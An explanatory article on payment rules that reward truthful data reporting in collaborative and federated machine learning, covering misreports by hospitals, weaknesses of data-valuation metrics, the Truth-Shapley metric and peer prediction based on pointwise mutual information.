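# Payment rules for truthful data reporting in collaborative machine learning, and why truthfulness is hard to enforce

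## Pooled training data and the reasons to misreport it

Collaborative machine learning trains one model on data that several organisations hold separately. A single hospital, bank or power company often has too few records, or too narrow a range of them, to train a good model alone. Pooling data helps, but each organisation decides what to submit, and whoever runs the pool usually cannot check submissions against the original records. In response, computer scientists and economists have proposed payment rules under which a participant expects to earn the most by submitting its data unaltered. These rules come from mechanism design, the part of game theory that looks for incentives to produce a desired behaviour.

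Three hospitals might want a model that uses measurements such as resting blood pressure to predict whether a patient has heart disease. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a payment rule on a case like this with 990 patient records. One hospital held about 300 records and the other two held about 200 each. Each hospital is a *party*, which holds one dataset and reports a dataset that may differ from it. The *mediator* collects the reports, computes the payments and trains the model. In this experiment, the mediator also kept the remaining 300 or so records as a test set that the parties never saw.

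A *misreport* is any reported dataset that differs from the one the party holds. Ordinary cleaning does not count, because Sim and colleagues define a party's true dataset as the one that fully captures what the party knows. A hospital may therefore correct a blood pressure reading that a nurse mistyped.

Sim and colleagues created their three hospitals by splitting one dataset, but the sizes are realistic. *FLamby* (Ogier du Terrail, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) includes heart-disease records from four real hospitals in the USA, Switzerland and Hungary, which had 303, 261, 130 and 46 patients, with 13 usable attributes per patient. The hospital with 303 patients has more reason to question what it gets in return for its data than the one with 46, which gains a great deal from pooling.

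### What the parties get in return

Contributors are rewarded with either money or something made from the data. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes marketplaces that pay contributors and consortia that give them access to the pool. Both usually give more to those who contribute more. The money may come from a buyer of the data or from the profits of the finished model.

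For hospitals, payment may be impossible because the law can restrict the sale of patient records. In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) propose barter instead, in which each pair of parties swaps records one for one, up to the smaller of their two holdings. A hospital with 300 records and a hospital with 200 would each receive 200. Alternatively, the mediator can train the joint model and give each party a version whose quality reflects its contribution, for instance by adding noise to the parameters. Money is easier to analyse, because a model given as a reward can't be better than the best model the pooled data allows.

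In pooling, the mediator receives the records themselves or statistics that summarise them. In *federated learning*, each party keeps its records. A server sends out the current model, each party trains it on its own records and returns only the parameter changes, and the server averages these changes and starts the next round. Hospitals like this arrangement for privacy reasons. In September 2026, seven European hospitals were testing a federated heart-data platform, DataTools4Heart, on real clinical data, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*.

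Federated training can be less accurate than pooled training. In the benchmark by Ogier du Terrail and colleagues, it matched pooled training on the heart-disease records but did worse on five of the seven datasets. It also makes honesty harder to reward, because the mediator sees only parameter updates, which a party can alter in every round. Sim and colleagues restrict their guarantee to pooled datasets partly for this reason.

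### Five misreports and their motives

| Misreport | Form that Sim and colleagues tested | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicating | Three copies of every record | Higher pay where pay grows with size |
| Withholding | Only half of the records | Privacy; keeping an edge over rivals |
| Relabelling | Wrong diagnoses on a fraction of the records | Privacy; harm to a competitor |
| Adding noise | Random error in every measurement | Privacy; harm to a competitor |
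| Inventing | Synthetic, mislabelled records unlike any real patient | Higher pay; saved collection cost |

The most obvious motive for misreporting data is money. If the mediator pays by the record, a party can copy records or make them up, and Clinton and colleagues point out that image generators and language models now make convincing fakes easy to produce. People already fabricate patient records for money without such tools. The US drug regulator, the FDA, describes a Florida case in which two people falsified at least hundreds of pages of clinical-trial documents and entered the results in the trial's databases. One of them submitted fraudulent invoices totalling $277,920. Weaver (2026), in *Florida doctor, staff members convicted of falsifying clinical trials*, reports further convictions in November 2026. None of these people were pooling data for machine learning, but a dishonest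 party to a pool would falsify records in the same way.

Collecting and cleaning data takes time, computing and expertise, so a party also saves money by not doing it. Under a barter contract, it can get real data in exchange for invented data. If nobody checks, a hospital that holds 200 records and invents another 100 would receive 300 real ones from its larger partner.

Privacy is a more respectable motive for misreporting. A hospital might blur its patients' ages or leave out the rarest cases without meaning to cheat anyone, but these changes still make the model worse.

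A participant can misreport to harm its competitors without spoiling its own model, as Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*. Suppose three hospitals want to know the average blood pressure of a patient group, and their own averages are 130, 132 and 134. If all three report honestly, the server averages their reports and announces 132. If the first hospital sends 160 instead of 130, the server announces 142. The first hospital knows that it added 30 to its report, which raised the average by 10, so it can subtract 10 and recover 132, while its rivals work with 142.

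Dorner and colleagues give each party a reward that rises with its rivals' average squared error and falls with its own:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert\theta_j-\mu\rVert^2-\lambda_i\lVert\theta_i-\mu\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the true value, $\theta_i$ is party $i$'s final estimate, $N$ is the number of parties, and $\lambda_i$ measures how much the party cares about its own accuracy compared with damage to the others. They found that under these rewards, rational parties often distort their reports so strongly that collaboration becomes useless.

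### Lying about the cost of data

A party can also send good data but lie about what the data cost to supply. Much of the literature on "truthful" data markets addresses only this lie. *A Theory of Pricing Private Data* (2012) predicts that an owner free to name a price will quote an impossibly high one.

Auctions deal with this well. Suppose the mediator needs one more dataset, and three hospitals could supply it at costs of $40,000, $55,000 and $70,000. The mediator buys from the lowest bidder but pays the second-lowest bid, $55,000. The winner cannot raise its payment by overstating its cost, and could lose the sale by trying.

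Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, apply a more general version, the Myerson payment, to data markets where the amount bought can vary. A seller with true unit cost $c$ reports $\hat c$, and the mediator buys an amount $f(\hat c)$ that shrinks as the reported cost grows. The payment is

$$\hat c\,f(\hat c)+\int_{\hat c}^{\infty} f(u)\,du .$$

The seller's profit is the payment minus the true cost $c\,f(\hat c)$, and its derivative with respect to the report is $(\hat c-c)\,f'(\hat c)$. Since $f'$ is never positive, profit cannot fall as the report rises to the true cost and cannot rise beyond it, so no report earns more than the honest one. Fan and colleagues prove that no smaller payment keeps sellers both honest and free from loss. They also show that simpler prices fail. For example, if the payment equals the performance that buyers would lose without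 the seller's data, the seller gains by misstating its cost.

None of this applies to lies about the data. In an auction, a party's report determines only how much it sells and at what price, and the goods are assumed to be sound. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (2014) explicitly assumes that people may refuse to hand over their data but cannot modify it. Without that assumption, the winning hospital can collect its $55,000 and deliver records for 200 invented patients.

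### Beliefs, equilibria and truthful rules

Most rules for honest data reporting rest on Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as the updating of probabilities. Suppose the model has a single unknown, the share of patients with a certain abnormal heart tracing who have heart disease. Everyone agrees beforehand that the share is either 20% or 50%, and that the two are equally likely. This starting belief is the *prior*. A hospital then looks at four such patients and finds that three have the disease. The *likelihood* is the probability of those records under each candidate value: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0064 if the share is 20%, and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 if it is 50%. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one:

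$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The *posterior*, the belief after seeing the data, assigns a 91% probability to the higher share. If the hospital submits every record twice, that probability rises to 99%, although nobody has learned anything new. If it instead leaves out one of the sick patients, the probability falls to 80%.

In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the mediator asks two hospitals whether the disease is common in their region and pays each $100 if their answers agree. Each hospital thinks it 80% likely that the other's records support the same answer as its own. If the other is honest, an honest answer earns $80 on average and a false one $20, so honesty by both hospitals is an equilibrium. But both always answering "common" is also an equilibrium, because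 if one hospital does so, the other earns the most by doing the same, whatever its own records show.

A *dominant strategy* is best no matter what the others do, as honest bidding is in the auction above. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (2025) sets the same goal for datasets, so that each party does best by disclosing its data in full and unaltered, whatever the others submit. Faltings notes in his survey, *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, that even a single check against the truth can make honesty dominant, where such a check is feasible. Otherwise, most rules provide only a *truthful equilibrium*, in which honesty maximises a party's expected payment provided the others are honest.

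Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, state the requirement for whole datasets. If party $i$ holds $D_i$ and the others honestly report $D_{-i}$, then for every alternative report $D_i'$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(D_i,D_{-i})\mid D_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(D_i',D_{-i})\mid D_i\big].$$

The average is taken over the data the others might hold, given what the party has seen. The party doesn't need to compute this average, but it does have to trust that reporting honestly earns it the most on average.

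The first of two further practical conditions is *individual rationality*, which means that no party can lose by taking part. A rule that paid $100 for agreement and charged $300 for disagreement would cost a hospital with a 70% chance of agreement $20 on average, so the hospital would stay away. Chen and colleagues rule this out by forbidding negative payments. This protects a hospital that already has its records, but one that still has to collect them may spend more than it is paid.

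The mediator also has a budget, and capping payments to stay within it can remove the incentive to report honestly. Suppose a rule would pay $120 for honest data and $110 for a padded version. A $100 cap would reduce both payments to $100.

### Why a constant payment is truthful and useless

The inequality above requires only that honesty earn at least as much as any misreport, so a mediator who pays every hospital $100 whatever it sends satisfies the definition. A hospital with 300 records can send ten, or 300 rows of random numbers, and still collect its $100. It has no financial reason to be honest, so any small outside gain from misreporting, such as an afternoon of saved work, is enough to give it a reason to misreport.

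The useful property is *strict truthfulness*, which means that every misreport that changes the inferred model lowers the expected payment. In the heart-tracing example, four invented patients, three of them sick, produce exactly the same posterior as the four real ones, so a strictly truthful rule may pay the same for both.

Even when a false report strictly lowers the expected payment, the loss may be too small to deter misreporting. A hospital that stands to gain $5,000 by hiding its rare cases will still hide them if doing so lowers its payment by only $500. Chen and colleagues therefore define a stronger requirement, that the expected loss be at least a constant $\alpha$ times the distance between the honest and the false posterior.

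The central difficulty is that a payment based only on a party's own report cannot reward honesty. The same report would pay best whatever the party's records showed, so honesty could be optimal for every possible dataset only if all reports earned the same, as they do under the constant payment. Comparing the report with something unrelated to the data, such as a coin toss, does not help. The mediator sees only reports, so it needs to compare each one with something statistically related to the party's true data. The party must not know what that comparison will be in advance, or it could tailor its report to match, for instance by discarding records that fit a known test set badly.

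The truth about heart disease would be the best standard for judging the hospitals' reports, but a mediator who knew it would not need their data. The mediator can instead compare each hospital's report with the other hospitals' reports, which are reliable only if those hospitals are honest, or with a *held-out test set*, which is data that the mediator owns and keeps from the parties. A mediator may have no such data, and Chen and colleagues warn that a biased test set can lead parties to bias their reports in the same direction.

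## How common data-valuation rules reward false reports

Most data-valuation rules compute a score on the assumption that every party submits its data honestly. Sim and colleagues examined four rules that need no test set and found a misreport that raises the score for each.

The simplest of the four rules counts records, so $v(D)=|D|$. A hospital with 200 patients that submits every record three times triples its score. The mediator can delete exact copies, but the hospital can get around this by changing one blood pressure reading in each copy or inventing patients.

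### Information gain

Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, value a dataset by how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters. For some common Bayesian regression models, this information gain is

$$v(D)=\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(I+\frac{K}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The matrix $K$ records how similar each patient's measurements are to every other patient's, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random error in the outcomes, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The determinant is larger for varied patients than for the same number of similar ones, so the rule seems to penalise copying.

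The score gives less credit for a copied record than for a new one, but still enough to reward copying. Suppose each record has a similarity of 1 with itself and $\sigma^2=1$. One patient then scores ½ log 2, or 0.35. Adding a second patient who has a similarity of 0 with the first raises the score to 0.69, while adding a copy of the first raises it to 0.55. Ten copies of one patient score 1.20, which is more than the 1.04 for three patients with no similarity to each other.

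This happens because the formula treats each copy as a new measurement with its own random error. A second real observation would help average out the error in the first, but a copy only repeats it. Sim and colleagues' general proof uses the fact that, on average, more data never increases uncertainty. Adding records therefore never lowers the information gain, whether or not the records are real. The 2020 scheme rewards each party with a model trained on noisy data, and parties with higher scores get models trained on less noisy data.

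### Volume

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, measure the diversity of a dataset by its volume:

$$v(D)=\sqrt{\det(X^\top X)}$$

Here $X$ is the table of measurements, with a row for each patient and a column for each feature. The volume is large when patients differ from one another in many directions.

If a party submits every record $k$ times, every entry of $X^\top X$ grows by a factor of $k$. With $f$ features, the determinant grows by $k^f$ and the volume by $k^{f/2}$. Sim and colleagues give the factor as $\sqrt{k}$, which is correct only for a single feature. For hospital records with 13 features, submitting each record twice would multiply the volume by about 90, compared with about 1.4 under their formula.

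A party can also pick the most profitable record to copy. Xu and colleagues prove that adding $m$ copies of a record $x$ multiplies the volume by

$$\sqrt{1+m\,x(X^\top X)^{-1}x^\top}.$$

This factor has no upper limit, and it is largest for patients whose measurements are unusual.

Xu and colleagues proposed the *robust volume* to address this weakness. It divides the space of possible measurements into small cubes, replaces the patients in each cube with a summary such as their average, and gives a small, capped bonus for additional patients in the same cube. With suitable settings, copying can raise the score by only about 10%, however many copies a party makes. Wider cubes also limit the gain from slightly altered copies, but they merge real patients who are similar. The cap doesn't stop a party from gaining by inventing patients, because a made-up patient in an empty cube counts as new.

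### False labels cost nothing

Neither information gain nor volume uses the labels, which in the hospital example are the diagnoses. A hospital could submit accurate measurements with random diagnoses and receive the same score as it would with the correct ones. Sim and colleagues point out that a party that does this gains privacy but makes everyone else's model worse. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark of data-valuation methods, also warns that volume is unsuitable for judging label quality.

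Xu and colleagues argue that ignoring labels is an advantage because noisy labels cannot distort a score that does not use them. That argument works for accidental errors, but not for a party that chooses its labels. Their own analysis shows that, for the same two tables of measurements, one can construct labels that make either table produce the better model. In their simulations with up to ten features, the dataset with the larger volume gave the smaller prediction error in more than half of the trials, which is a weak basis for payment even when everyone is honest.

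### Distance from the prior

A rule from *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) does take labels into account. It pays for the distance between the posterior and the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$v(D)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid D)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\!\left[\log\frac{p(\theta\mid D)}{p(\theta)}\right]$$

The idea is that informative data changes beliefs a lot, but exaggerated data changes them even more. In the earlier heart-tracing example, honest records from four patients, three of them sick, raise the probability of the higher disease rate from 50% to 91% and score 0.38. If the hospital changes the healthy patient's diagnosis to sick, the probability rises to 98% and the score to 0.58. If it instead submits the four honest records twice, the score is 0.64.

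Sim and colleagues prove the general result for exponential families, a wide class of models in which the posterior depends on the data only through a short list of totals $s$, such as the number of patients and the number who are sick. If a party multiplies these totals by $\kappa$, the score changes at the rate

$$\frac{dv}{d\kappa}=\kappa\,s^\top H s\;\ge\;0,$$

where $H$ is a covariance matrix, so the product cannot be negative. Submitting every record twice corresponds to $\kappa=2$. A party does not have to scale its real data at all, since any dataset that pushes the posterior far enough from the prior will score well.

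### Accuracy on a known test set

Comparing the data with a test set removes some of these problems. *LAVA* (2023) scores a dataset by its statistical distance from a test set, and repeating the whole dataset five times left the score unchanged. Copying only the best record unbalances the dataset, which increases the distance and worsens the score. But a party that knows the test set can choose its records to match.

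The usual way to value a party's data with a test set is to train a model on the data and measure the model's accuracy on the test set. A party can gain under this rule by discarding good records, as an example adapted from *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2024) shows. Suppose patients have heart disease exactly when a certain blood marker, measured from 0 to 100, is above 50. Nobody knows this cut-off, so training places it halfway between the lowest reading among sick patients and the highest among healthy ones, which leaves the widest margin on both sides. A specialist hospital has 90 sick patients and 10 healthy ones, with each group's readings spread evenly over its range, and it knows that half of the patients in the test set are sick.

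The lowest of the 90 sick patients is typically at about 50.5, and the highest of the 10 healthy ones at about 45.5, so the trained cut-off is 48. It misdiagnoses the 4% of healthy patients between 48 and 50, who make up 2% of the test set. If the hospital discards its lowest sick patient, the cut-off moves up to 48.3 and the error falls to 1.7%. If it discards the lowest seven, the cut-off reaches 49.9 and the error falls almost to zero.

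The hospital can work this out without knowing the true cut-off. Its sick patients are packed nine times as densely as its healthy ones, so the boundary is probably much closer to the lowest sick patient than to the highest healthy one. How much the hospital gains from the trick depends on the mix of patients in the test set. If 90% of the test patients were sick, the honest cut-off would misdiagnose only 0.4% of them, so the hospital would gain little.

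The discarded patients' records gave the most precise information about where the boundary lies. Suppose a second hospital contributes 90 healthy patients and 10 sick ones, so that its highest healthy patient is at about 49.5. With honest data from both hospitals, the pooled cut-off would be 50. Discarding the seven patients raises the first hospital's score but moves the pooled cut-off to about 51.9, so the joint model misses nearly 4% of the sick.

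Chen, Qi and colleagues tested a similar trick on three image datasets. They removed training images until an irrelevant feature, such as the background colour of handwritten digits, was as common as in the test set. This added no information about the task, but test accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. They also trained a language model to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Compared with a random selection, a training set of near-identical examples gave higher accuracy on test questions from the same source (92.6% against 92.2%) but lower accuracy on judgements from Reddit (57.1% against 57.5%). The pattern fits their argument, although differences this small are weak evidence on their own.

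*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) examined schemes that pay providers according to how much their data influences a model. Imperceptible changes to the data raised the attacker's payment to between 185% and 643% of its original level. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) found that someone who copies an existing dataset can take part of the value that would otherwise go to its creators.

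### Inflating a contribution in federated learning

*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes how a party can cheat when its contribution is measured, even if it trained the final model honestly.

The server measures what a block of data contributes by training the model with and without it and comparing the results. A mediator that holds all the data can do this alone. A federated server has to ask the parties to retrain on selected blocks, and it cannot see which records they use. Suppose the full model is 82% accurate and would be 80% accurate without a hospital's records from last year, so those records contribute 2 percentage points. When the server asks for a model without them, the hospital can scramble its remaining records so that accuracy drops to 60%. Last year's records then appear to contribute 22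 points. The final model is unaffected because the server trained it before the valuation began.

The same trick works on the most common valuation metrics. These are *linear*, meaning that each can be written as a weighted sum of the accuracies of all the retrained models:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\beta_i(S)\,v(S)$$

Here $v(S)$ is the accuracy of the model trained on the set of blocks $S$, and $\beta_i(S)$ is the weight of that model in party $i$'s value. The party improves models with positive weights by training on all of its data instead of the requested blocks, and spoils models with negative weights by training on corrupted data. The Shapley value averages what each block adds to every possible group of other blocks. Under this rule, a party that owns a third of all blocks gains by improving any retrained model in which it supplies more than a third of the blocks and by spoiling any in which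 it supplies less.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on seven tasks and three federated training methods. Each test had three parties, one of whom cheated. The table shows the average change in measured value.

| Valuation metric | Cheating party | Other parties together |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave-one-out | +97% | 0% |
| Beta Shapley | +85% | −35% |
| Shapley | +77% | −90% |
| Banzhaf | +51% | −71% |
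| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% |

Leave-one-out measures how much accuracy falls when one block is missing. Beta Shapley and Banzhaf are variants of the Shapley value with different weights. The figures are symmetric percentage changes, usually defined as the change divided by the average of the old and new values. By that definition, a 77% rise in a single case would mean that the value had more than doubled. If a server uses the values to choose data for future training, the attack also distorts that choice. With the Shapley value, choosing the blocks with the highest inflated values reduced model performance by 5% on average.

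Hiding which blocks are under test does not solve the problem, because the server still has to tell each party which of its own blocks to use. From this, the party can estimate whether a good or a bad model would help it.

Zheng and colleagues' own metric, Truth-Shapley, is also linear, but it calculates each party's total only from models in which every party uses either all of its data or none:

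$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|N|-|C|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(D_C\cup D_i)-v(D_C)\big)$$

$N$ is the set of all parties, $C$ is a group that excludes party $i$, and $D_C$ is that group's combined data. The models that lower party $i$'s total are trained without it, so it cannot spoil them. It takes part only in models that raise its total, and it wants those to be as good as possible. A second calculation divides the total among the party's blocks, and misreporting at that stage could change the division but not the total.

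The zeros in the table follow from this design. The attack has nothing to manipulate under Truth-Shapley, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not test the metric against other kinds of cheating.

The guarantee also assumes that each party believes its full dataset is the best it could use for the joint model. This excludes a party that wants to poison the model, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves out the problem of the known test set. A specialist hospital that expects a higher score after discarding seven patients would consider the reduced dataset its best, and Truth-Shapley would reward it for using that dataset in both training and valuation. The metric makes parties consistent, but it does not make them report the data they really hold.

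### Why part of the score must stay hidden

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) points out that once scores determine money or access, providers have a reason to improve their scores instead of their data. Sim and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They address it by basing part of the score on something no party knows.

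The formula can be public. If the hospital with 90 sick patients does not know the make-up of the test set, it cannot tell whether to discard any patient records, or how many.

A rule based on accuracy can fail to penalize false reports even when the test set is secret, because accuracy measures only whether the model's most likely diagnosis is correct. Sim and colleagues note that a party can alter its data in ways that change the model without changing its most likely answers. If a hospital's false records reduce the model's confidence in a correct diagnosis from 95% to 60%, accuracy stays the same and the hospital loses nothing. A strictly truthful rule has to score the probabilities the model assigns.

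## Paying a party for how well its data predicts the others' data

A mediator without a test set can still check each party's report against the others'. Paying for agreement, the obvious method, punishes anyone whose honest answer is unusual. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) proposes a different method, called *peer prediction*.

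In their example, customers rate a product that is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product satisfies 85% of customers and a poor one satisfies 45%. A dissatisfied customer suspects that the product is poor, but still thinks it 54% likely that the next customer will be satisfied. If the website pays for matching ratings, she can expect to earn more by pretending to be satisfied.

Under peer prediction, the website converts each rating into a forecast of the next one and pays the customer according to how accurate the forecast was. A "satisfied" rating implies a 71% chance that the next customer will be satisfied, and a "dissatisfied" rating implies a 54% chance. The payment is the logarithm of the forecast probability of the rating that actually follows. The dissatisfied customer expects a payment of −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. The website can add a constant to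 make the payments positive.

### The logarithmic scoring rule

This payment is the *logarithmic scoring rule*. A forecaster gives a probability $q(x)$ for every possible outcome $x$ and receives $\log q(x)$ for the outcome that occurs. If the forecaster really believes $p$, announcing $q$ instead lowers the expected score by

$$\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

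The loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. To see why, note that $\log y\le y-1$ for every positive $y$. Therefore

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\;\le\;\sum_x \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\le 0,$$

and the two sides are equal only if $q=p$. A forecaster who wants the highest expected score should announce exactly what it believes.

### From forecasts to datasets

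This rule would be hard to apply directly to hospital records. The mediator would have to forecast the other hospitals' datasets from one hospital's dataset, which requires knowing how blood pressure, age and every other measurement vary among patients.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Water from Two Rocks*, found a way around this. They consider two people, Alice and Bob, who have different evidence about whether a start-up company will succeed. An organiser wants to pay them for honest forecasts immediately, before anyone knows the outcome. Both receive

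$$\log\sum_y\frac{p_A(y)\,p_B(y)}{p(y)},$$

where $p_A(y)$ and $p_B(y)$ are their stated probabilities of outcome $y$ and $p(y)$ is the prior. Chen and colleagues adapted this to data collection. The parties submit datasets, and the mediator computes the posteriors that take the place of Alice's and Bob's forecasts.

The formula equals the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two pieces of evidence. For party $i$'s dataset $D_i$ and the other parties' combined data $D_{-i}$, it is

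$$\mathrm{PMI}(D_i,D_{-i})=\log\frac{p(D_{-i}\mid D_i)}{p(D_{-i})}=\log\frac{p(D_i,D_{-i})}{p(D_i)\,p(D_{-i})}.$$

PMI is positive if seeing the party's data makes the others' data more probable, negative if it makes them less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. Both papers use "PMI" to mean the ratio before taking the logarithm, so what Chen and colleagues call "log PMI" is PMI in the usual sense.

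To get from this definition to the posteriors, assume that the datasets are related only through the model parameters $\theta$. This is *conditional independence*, and it means that

$$p(D_i,D_{-i})=\int p(D_i\mid\theta)\,p(D_{-i}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(D_i\mid\theta)=p(\theta\mid D_i)\,p(D_i)/p(\theta)$, and the same holds for $D_{-i}$. After substituting both, the factors $p(D_i)$ and $p(D_{-i})$ cancel and leave

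$$\mathrm{PMI}(D_i,D_{-i})=\log\int\frac{p(\theta\mid D_i)\,p(\theta\mid D_{-i})}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

The mediator therefore needs only the prior and two posteriors. In a regression that predicts heart disease from blood pressure, the mediator must specify how the disease depends on blood pressure, but not how blood pressure is distributed among each hospital's patients. The integral can still be hard to compute for complex models. Payment against a test set can use a simpler formula that evaluates the posteriors at a single value of $\theta$.

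### Why honest reporting earns the most

Suppose a party holds $D_i$ and reports $D_i'$, while the others are honest. Its score is

$$\log p(D_{-i}\mid D_i')-\log p(D_{-i}).$$

The party cannot influence $\log p(D_{-i})$, which does not depend on its report. What remains is the logarithmic score of a forecast about the others' data. The party's real belief about those data is $p(D_{-i}\mid D_i)$, so misreporting lowers its expected score by

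$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(D_{-i}\mid D_i)\,\big\|\,p(D_{-i}\mid D_i')\big)\;\ge\;0.$$

*Truthful Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (Zheng, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives the proof in this form. The proof makes no assumption about how the false dataset differs from the real one, so it applies to duplicating, withholding, altering and inventing records.

### A coin example

Suppose the only unknown is the probability that a coin lands heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Party A has flipped the coin twice and seen two heads. Party B has flipped it once and will report the result honestly.

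With this prior, someone who has seen $h$ heads in $n$ flips should assign probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ to heads on the next flip. Party A therefore thinks B has heads with probability 75%, up from 50% before seeing any data. If A reports honestly and B has heads, A's score is log(0.75/0.5), or 0.405. If B has tails, the score is log(0.25/0.5), or −0.693. The integral gives the same answers. For heads, A's posterior is $3\theta^2$, B's is $2\theta$ and the prior is 1, so the integral is $\int_0^1 6\theta^3\,d\theta=1.5$, which equals 0.75/0.5.

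Weighting the two scores by 75% and 25% gives A's expected score for each possible report.

| A's report | Implied chance of heads | Score if B has heads | Score if B has tails | Expected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two heads (honest) | 75% | 0.405 | −0.693 | 0.131 |
| One head (one withheld) | 67% | 0.288 | −0.405 | 0.114 |
| Four heads (duplicated) | 83% | 0.511 | −1.099 | 0.108 |
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
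| Two tails (altered) | 25% | −0.693 | 0.405 | −0.418 |

Duplicating data raises the score under the rules that pay for size, information gain or distance from the prior. But it lowers the expected score under PMI, because it makes the mediator's forecast too confident. Party A gains a little if B has heads and loses a lot if B has tails.

Some duplication still doesn't change the score. If A saw one head and one tail, the implied chance of heads is 50% whether A submits each flip once or twice. The score is zero in both cases, although the duplicated data make the mediator more certain that the coin is nearly fair. A single flip from B can only test the implied chance of heads, not how certain the mediator should be about it.

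If B has two flips, duplication does lower A's expected score, but only by a tiny amount, from 0.0097 to 0.0080. Someone who is more certain that the coin is nearly fair should expect B's two flips to differ more often, so the duplicated report gives this outcome a probability of 43%, compared with 40% for the honest report.

The example also shows that parties who do the same honest work can expect different payments. If two parties each flip the coin twice, one that sees two heads expects 0.131 from a comparison with B's single flip, while one that sees a head and a tail expects nothing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee higher expected payments for datasets that give more accurate posteriors.

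### The data-processing inequality

Before anyone has seen any data, an honest party's average score is the *mutual information* between its data and the others':

$$I(D_i;D_{-i})=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{PMI}(D_i,D_{-i})\big].$$

In the coin example, A's two flips match two-thirds of the time, which gives an expected score of 0.131, and differ one-third of the time, which gives zero. The mutual information is therefore 0.087.

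The *data-processing inequality* states that a party cannot increase this quantity by processing its data:

$$I(D_i';D_{-i})\;\le\;I(D_i;D_{-i})$$

This is because the party makes $D_i'$ from $D_i$ without seeing the others' data, so someone who already has $D_i$ learns nothing more about those data from $D_i'$. For example, if A always throws away its second flip, the mutual information drops from 0.087 to 0.057.

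Chen and colleagues introduce their payment rule with this inequality, but the inequality alone does not rule out every misreport. Duplicating every flip or swapping heads and tails destroys no information, since anyone who knew what A had done could undo it. These misreports still lower the score because the mediator does not know what A did and takes the report at face value.

For a party with a fixed habit of misreporting, the average score is

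$$I(D_i';D_{-i})-\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(D_{-i}\mid D_i')\,\big\|\,q(D_{-i}\mid D_i')\big)\Big].$$

Here $p$ is what the report really implies, given the party's reporting habit, and $q$ is what the mediator infers from the report. If A always duplicates its flips, the mutual information remains 0.087 but the average score falls to 0.072. If A always swaps heads and tails, the average score is −0.279. So a party can lower its average score by destroying information, by misleading the mediator about what the information means, or both.

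### Turning scores into payments

Mutual information is never negative, so an honest party does not lose on average. It can still lose on a particular occasion, as A does when B has tails. The first mechanism that Chen and colleagues propose, Mechanism 1, removes this risk and keeps the total within a budget $B$. The mediator

1. collects the datasets from all $n$ parties,
2. gives each party the score $s_i=\mathrm{PMI}(D_i,D_{-i})$, and
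3. pays each party

$$r_i=\frac{B}{n}\cdot\frac{s_i-L}{R-L}.$$

$L$ and $R$ are lower and upper limits on the score, so every payment lies between 0 and $B/n$. The limits don't depend on the party's report, so rescaling the score doesn't change which report is best. If a report is so incompatible with the others' data that the ratio inside the logarithm is zero, the score is undefined and the party receives nothing.

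Suppose A can earn at most $100 and the mediator accepts at most four flips from it. The lowest possible score is then −1.099 and the highest is 0.511. An honest report of two heads pays $93.45 if B has heads and $25.19 if B has tails, or $76.39 on average. Duplicating the flips lowers the average to $75.00. Reporting nothing still pays $68.26, so a party with no data also gets paid.

Finding the limits can be difficult. When the parameters have only finitely many candidate values, Chen and colleagues give a quick way to compute them. The upper limit is

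$$R=\log\frac{1}{\min_\theta p(\theta)}.$$

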